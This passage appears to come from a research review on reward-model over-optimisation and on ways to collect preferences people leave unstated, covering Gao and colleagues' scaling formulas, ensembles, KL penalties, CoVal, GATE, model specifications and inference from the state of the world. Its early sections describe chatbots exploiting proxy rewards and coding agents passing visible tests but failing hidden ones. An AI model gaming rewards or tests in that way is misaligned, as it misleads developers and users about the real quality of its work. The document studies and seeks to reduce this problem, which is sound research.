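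At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. The researchers measured distance from the original chatbot by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the probabilities of its answers have changed. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

when they generated many answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, and

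R = d(α − β log d)

when they used reinforcement learning. The coefficient α represents the initial gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy eat into it. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to the starting level at twice that distance. The researchers arrived at it from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, which means optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. Training them on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot did not noticeably worsen the problem, but the researchers tested only two sizes.

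Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving higher scores to longer answers after length has stopped helping. They also compare the decline to what happens when a goal omits relevant features, the case in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimisation can do unlimited harm. But they acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture differences between the labels and what people really want. If human raters leave something out, a gold model trained on their choices may leave it out too, and answers could then get worse in ways people care about even while the gold score rises.

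Later work tested safeguards such as ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models and can mark an answer down when the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human preferences and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially if the members came from different pretraining runs. Some over-optimisation remained because the members sometimes shared an error. Chatbots tuned for helpfulness still overused formulaic answers, and summarisers tuned for quality still wrote too much. Shared errors are a particular concern for reporting bias, because if every member learned from text and raters that omit the same things, their agreement would not show that an answer is good.

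Another safeguard is the usual penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that how well this penalty works depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If these errors are rare enough, a weaker penalty can allow very large real gains. If they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models the researchers measured, but they warn that this may not be true of future sources of reward.

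The 2026 formula from Aouad and colleagues adds a rule for how much optimisation a dataset can support. The limit K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data allows the same small additional change. They tested this by selecting and reweighting existing answers, without training a chatbot or using human raters.

None of these studies shows that more capable chatbots must exploit reward models more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that they will, because reducing complex values to one score gives the same score to behaviours that differ in ways people care about, and more capable models are better at finding those blind spots. *SpecBench* (2026) provides some contrary evidence from coding. Agents write software that has to pass visible tests, and hidden tests then check whether it works in realistic use. Models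 with more general knowledge had a smaller gap between the visible and hidden results, apparently because they were better at inferring what the visible tests were for, but even the strongest models had a gap.

### Whether a better pretrained model can fill the gaps

The coding result supports a more optimistic view, that pretraining supplies the information raters leave out. Larger language models learned the usual colours of objects even though writers seldom mention those colours, and recent models estimate everyday social norms accurately. A reward model built on such a model might need only a few comparisons to learn that raters want a good answer in the ordinary sense, including all the requirements they don't state.

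Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons from all of StackExchange and another only on those from its mathematics board. The mathematics model scored 83.3% on a test covering chat, reasoning and safety, compared with 84.4% for the other. Votes on mathematics answers contain little information about safe behaviour, so the mathematics model probably got much of what it needed from pretraining. The scores are averages, however, and could hide a weaker result on safety.

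They also found that training on forum votes made later training on human preference data more effective, especially when those data were scarce. The gain exceeded 10% on some tests. This shows the value of earlier training, but that training used 15 million human judgements, not just ordinary text.

Pretraining fills gaps differently in different models. Llama and Gemma start from different values, so they cannot both have supplied exactly what raters left unsaid. A model can also recognise a preference without acting on it. The models in the Deep Value Benchmark could recognise values when told what to look for, but mostly followed style when they had to infer what a user wanted.

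A direct test would start with a preference that people rarely state but confirm when asked. Researchers would build comparisons in which the two answers always tie on that preference, train reward models on them using language models of several families and sizes, and then test the reward models on pairs that differ on it. If the optimistic view is right and pretraining supplies the missing preference, reward models built on better base models should agree more closely with fresh human judgements, and the families should converge. If the families still disagree, or agree with each other but not with people, pretraining isn't supplying the preference. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after optimising a chatbot against each reward model, because rare errors that hardly affect accuracy on ordinary pairs can dominate the answers that optimisation selects.

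## Methods for collecting what people leave unsaid

Developers can learn what raters leave unsaid instead of relying on pretraining to supply it. They can ask people for their reasons, show them answers that differ in qualities they might not mention, write the missing requirements down, or question users directly. They can also infer preferences from what people have already done, and think harder about how people decide what to mention.

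Several of these methods improve predictions of what people will choose, usually by a modest amount. But the experiments with human participants mostly covered topics on which people differ, such as taste in films or contested political questions. None isolated preferences that people leave unstated because everyone shares them, so the evidence on collecting those preferences is indirect.

### Asking people for their reasons

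Most preference datasets record which answer a rater chose but not why. *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), records both. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

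After filtering out unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They released a full version, in which criteria may conflict, and a core version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. The core version is easier to apply but favours the dominant views among the participants.

Asking for criteria can bring out requirements that people normally take for granted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria count it as a fault if an answer fails to mention Senegal or discusses another country, which hardly anyone asking that question would think to specify.

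However, the scoring gives such additions little weight. Participants did not see what others had added, so each added criterion has only one rating. In the full version, a criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion with 16 ratings therefore counts twice as much as an added one with the same average rating. Showing the additions to other participants would help separate requirements that only one person cares about from those that only one person thought to mention.

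To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking more often, on about three-quarters of the pairs. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people disagree and a single score can't match all of them. The researchers present the scores mainly as a tool for auditing models, and warn that a model trained to maximise them might satisfy the criteria only superficially.

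People can also check reasons that a model proposes. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model read pairs of options and write reasons for choosing each one. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth, and judges how the options compare on each. The researchers then match each dimension to a direction in the 4,096 numbers that a second model uses to represent an option, so they can learn a person's preferences as 10 or 15 weights instead of 4,096.

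They tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some also saw three inferences about their preferences, which they could keep, remove, or adjust on a five-step scale. The table shows the change in how accurately the method predicted choices it had not been trained on.

| What participants did | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
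|---|---|---|---|
| Chose only | Random dimensions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Chose, then kept or removed inferences | Named dimensions without feedback | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Chose, then adjusted inferences | Named dimensions without feedback | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The random dimensions in the first row are a weak comparison. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that uses no reasons, produced dimensions that predicted choices about as well on films, though not on dilemmas. The other two rows show what people's corrections added, which was most when the method had seen only a few choices. Participants who kept or removed inferences about films preferred the resulting summary of their tastes even though it predicted their choices no better, so people's approval of a description doesn't prove that it is accurate.

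Corrections like these could, in principle, supply a weight that comparisons leave undetermined. The method looks for weights that make a person's choices probable, but it penalises a weight w for being far from zero (with strength λ) and far from the value w̄ implied by the person's corrections (with strength μ). If the options always tie on a dimension, the choices have no effect on its weight, and the two penalties alone give

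w = μw̄ / (λ + μ)

For moral dilemmas, the best settings were usually λ = 0.001 and μ between 0.01 and 1. With these settings, the fitted weight would be at least 91% of the value the person had indicated, even if none of their choices were informative.

But the interface would not collect this value, because after each choice it displays the three dimensions on which the options differ most and so would never show one on which they always tie. Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted dimensions from chatbot answers but didn't test them with people. Those dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

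### Building comparisons that differ on the missing feature

Developers can also make sure that raters see answers that differ in the quality being measured. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, released in 2022, is an early example. Ordinary requests seldom lead to harmful answers, so for the harmlessness part of the dataset, crowd workers tried to provoke such answers and then judged which of two was more harmful. In the experiment on hidden context, a reward model trained only on these comparisons preferred harmful answers far less often than one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons.

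CoVal is a current example of varying the answers on purpose. Hitzig and colleagues had a language model list different points of view on the ideal answer to a prompt, then write answers that reflected them. They did not compare this with ordinary sampling. But in their follow-up study, participants chose the higher-scoring answer more reliably when the two scores were further apart, and their choices were close to chance when the scores were similar.

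Writing answers from different points of view creates differences where people disagree. It is less useful for finding what everyone takes for granted, because all the answers would probably meet a requirement that everyone accepts, and so would tie on it. To measure such a requirement, someone has to write an answer that breaks it.

To learn about an unstated requirement from people's choices between two answers, researchers have to name the requirement first so that they can write an answer that breaks it, as with the counterfactual pairs that reduced reward models' preference for jargon. The answer that breaks the requirement also has to be better in some other way, or the choices won't show how much the requirement matters.

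### Writing the principles down

Developers can state their requirements directly and train a model on them. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to short written principles. A model also judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and those judgements replaced human ratings of harmlessness.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is a much broader document about how its models should behave. The company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Anthropic wrote the new version because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, SiliconANGLE reports in *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says the document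 now gives reasons for its guidance, which the company thinks makes training more likely to produce good values. A model that has learned the reason for a rule might apply that reason to a case the guidance doesn't mention.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its two main kinds of guidance. Hard rules apply whatever the user wants, and defaults are the company's best guess at what people want when they haven't stated a preference. The defaults are therefore an attempt to write down what users leave unsaid. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests them on scenarios based on it. It reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Because the tests are built from the document's assertions, a model could pass all of them and still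 break a requirement the document leaves out.

People who write specifications for model behaviour may also omit what they find obvious, though they clearly don't omit all of it. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to avoid factual, reasoning and formatting errors, which few people would bother to tell a colleague. OpenAI is this explicit because models may fail to work out the right behaviour from general goals and rarely know a user's full situation. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and the company revises the document in response to public criticism. This should catch some omissions, although people at the same company may well take similar things for granted.

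Other practices allow more omissions. The document contains relatively few examples, usually of hard cases near the boundary of a rule. These are more informative to human readers, its main audience, but the easy cases go unstated. OpenAI also drops guidance that models no longer need, such as an early instruction to show their work on difficult calculations, which they have since learned to do through reinforcement learning. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. As with prompts, leaving out what a model already does is reasonable only if developers keep testing for it.

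Asking people outside OpenAI could reveal gaps in its Model Spec, but CoVal isn't well suited to finding them. Hitzig and colleagues based CoVal's prompts on principles from the Model Spec that people might dispute, so the resulting criteria can show how people disagree about those principles but are less likely to reveal a missing one. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps. Those rulings usually come after something has gone wrong or someone has complained.

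### Questioning the user

A chatbot can ask people for their individual preferences, which general principles can't supply. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In their experiments with 388 participants, GPT-4 questioned some for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should treat as valid. It asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions, or made up cases for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles, labelled existing examples.

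GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases from their answers, which were included in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters. Questioning led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten settings, or seven of ten when the researchers also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better in every setting, though on moral reasoning the study had too few participants to rule out chance. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

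The written paragraphs about email addresses slightly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4's predictions. This may have been chance, but Li and colleagues also found that some participants didn't follow the rules they had written. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". This participant apparently described the typical address and forgot an exception that was easy to recognise on sight. The example suggests that concrete cases can bring out preferences that people leave out of a general description.

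The experiment doesn't show whether asking questions recovers preferences that everybody shares. The researchers chose subjects on which people differ, and the average disagreement on a test question was about that of a 78–22 split. They explain that if everyone agreed, a model could do well using what it already knew. But the model could do so only if it had learned the shared preference, which may be missing from the text it was trained on.

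Later work trains models to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a profile of a user's preferences and generate questions that the profile answers. They remove the answers step by step, then train a model to ask questions that recover them. They report that this made the model much better at moving from general to specific questions. However, the training does not cover preferences that the profile omits.

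*Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes another method, in which a model asks simulated users questions, and researchers score each question by the accuracy of the final answer. They then train the model to ask only when necessary. Simulated users are cheap but may be a poor guide to people's values. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with different backgrounds, it imitated real participants well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. *Let Me Clarify* concludes that, despite this research, models rarely ask for clarification in practice.

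### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

People's past actions can reveal preferences they didn't think to state. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it.

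The robot considers different sets of weights θ that might describe what Alice wants, including how much she minds broken vases. For each one, it works out how probable it is that the room would look as it does now:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the current state of the room, τ is a possible history of Alice's actions and their effects, and the sum covers every history that ends in s₀. The method assumes that Alice usually but not always chose actions that served her preferences. It then looks for the weights that make the current state most probable, while also favoring weights that seemed likely beforehand.

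A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to Alice caring about the vase, in which case she never breaks it. If she doesn't care, she has a 50% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. If she has crossed once and the vase is intact, the probability that she cares rises from 50% to 67%. After ten crossings it is 99.9%. But if the vase stands in a corner that she never passes, it would have survived either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

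Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. They combined the inferred preferences with the robot's incomplete instructions, then compared this approach with two others: following the instructions alone, and using an existing method that penalises actions that make some states unreachable.

| Task | Instructions alone | Penalty for unreachable states | Inference from current state |
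|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace a train's battery without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

The method can infer what Alice wants done as well as what she wants left alone. For example, the robot collected apples because two were already in a basket. It broke the vase in the last test because Alice had had no reason to go near it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

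The researchers supplied much of the necessary knowledge. They gave the robot an exact model of how its world worked and a list of features that already included broken vases, even though Alice hadn't mentioned them. The method also depends on assumptions about the past. If the robot greatly overestimates how much time Alice had, it will treat two apples in a basket as evidence that she doesn't care much for apples.

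Alice might also have walked around the vase because she thought the direct route was blocked. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found that when people may have false beliefs or biases, a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences.

This method can miss some of the most basic preferences because people's actions don't reveal them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but their actions aren't the reason it is there, so the method would not infer that they want it. The researchers consider this limitation unimportant for household robots but possibly important for more capable systems.

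The same reasoning could in principle apply to preference data where answers tie on safety because developers had already trained the model to avoid dangerous advice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as if it were a choice between possible states, which puts it in the same mathematical form as other kinds of feedback. Applying this to a chatbot would require a model of how developers' decisions shaped the dataset, which is much harder to specify than a model of how a vase breaks.

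### Interpreting how people choose what to show

A learner should interpret someone's behaviour differently depending on whether that person is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two kinds of people a robot might learn from. A literal human does what is best for the task, while a teaching human also chooses actions that will inform the robot.

Suppose a robot already has permission to walk on the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both humans stay on the pavement.

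The robot starts out undecided and sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it should put the probability that grass is forbidden at 67%. If it assumes the person is teaching, it should be certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed.

A robot makes a worse mistake when it wrongly assumes a person is teaching than when it wrongly assumes the person is literal. Suppose grass is allowed and the person is literal. Half the time, the person will happen to use the pavement, and a robot that expects teaching will become certain that grass is forbidden. If a teacher stays on the pavement because grass really is forbidden, a robot that assumes a literal human will reach the right conclusion with too little confidence.

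Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the human and the robot share the same goal. The combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. a teaching human with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teaching human with a robot that expects literal behaviour
3. a literal human with a robot that expects literal behaviour
4. a literal human with a robot that expects teaching

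When the human is teaching, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal robot, and when the human is literal, the literal robot does at least as well as the one that expects teaching, because each robot responds in the best way to the kind of human it expects. The literal robot also does at least as well with a teaching human as with a literal one, because the teaching human adapts to it.

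They also used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants only had to score well themselves, while others knew that a learner would see their route. The robots had to infer which colours were dangerous. As the proof predicts, robots did worse when they assumed that people who were only trying to score well were teaching than when they interpreted teachers literally. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference could be due to chance.

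The robot that used the teaching model was at a disadvantage partly because people who are asked to teach don't always do so in the way the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mix of people lowered the robot's accuracy to 90%, which doesn't fully explain its disadvantage. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help.

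A learner also has to interpret what people don't mention. When Alice says nothing about vases, a robot that assumes she is teaching it everything important may conclude that vases don't matter. A robot that takes her instruction literally learns little about vases from her silence. Neither model quite describes reporting bias, in which people leave something out because they assume the listener already knows it. They may be trying to teach but have misjudged what the learner knows. Milli and Dragan did not study this mistake. In their model, the teaching human chooses demonstrations with an accurate idea of how the robot will interpret them.

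Any method that draws conclusions from silence, including the correction for users who don't copy an answer, depends on assumptions about how people respond. Better assumptions can make existing feedback more informative, but wrong ones can lead a system to assign high confidence to preferences that people don't have.

### Knowing what to ask about

Asking for reasons, building comparisons, writing principles and questioning users all require someone to know what to ask about. Image captioners, for example, mostly added just the details their instructions asked for. A developer who has never thought of a requirement can't put it in a list of criteria, write an answer that breaks it, or make it a principle.

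Open-ended questions reduce this problem. Participants in CoVal could add any criterion they liked, and GATE's open-ended questions let people raise subjects that GPT-4 had not. But these formats still rely on people to think of the requirements they had overlooked.

Language models could help by proposing requirements for people to confirm or reject. A model can easily generate thousands of candidates, including ones that a person would find too obvious to suggest. Yes-or-no questions worked well for Li and colleagues, and recognising a preference is often easier than recalling it. However, a model that learned from text may fail to propose the things that writers leave out. If it did propose them, most of its questions would seem pointless to the people answering, who would repeatedly have to confirm obvious requirements, such as that a recipe shouldn't be poisonous.
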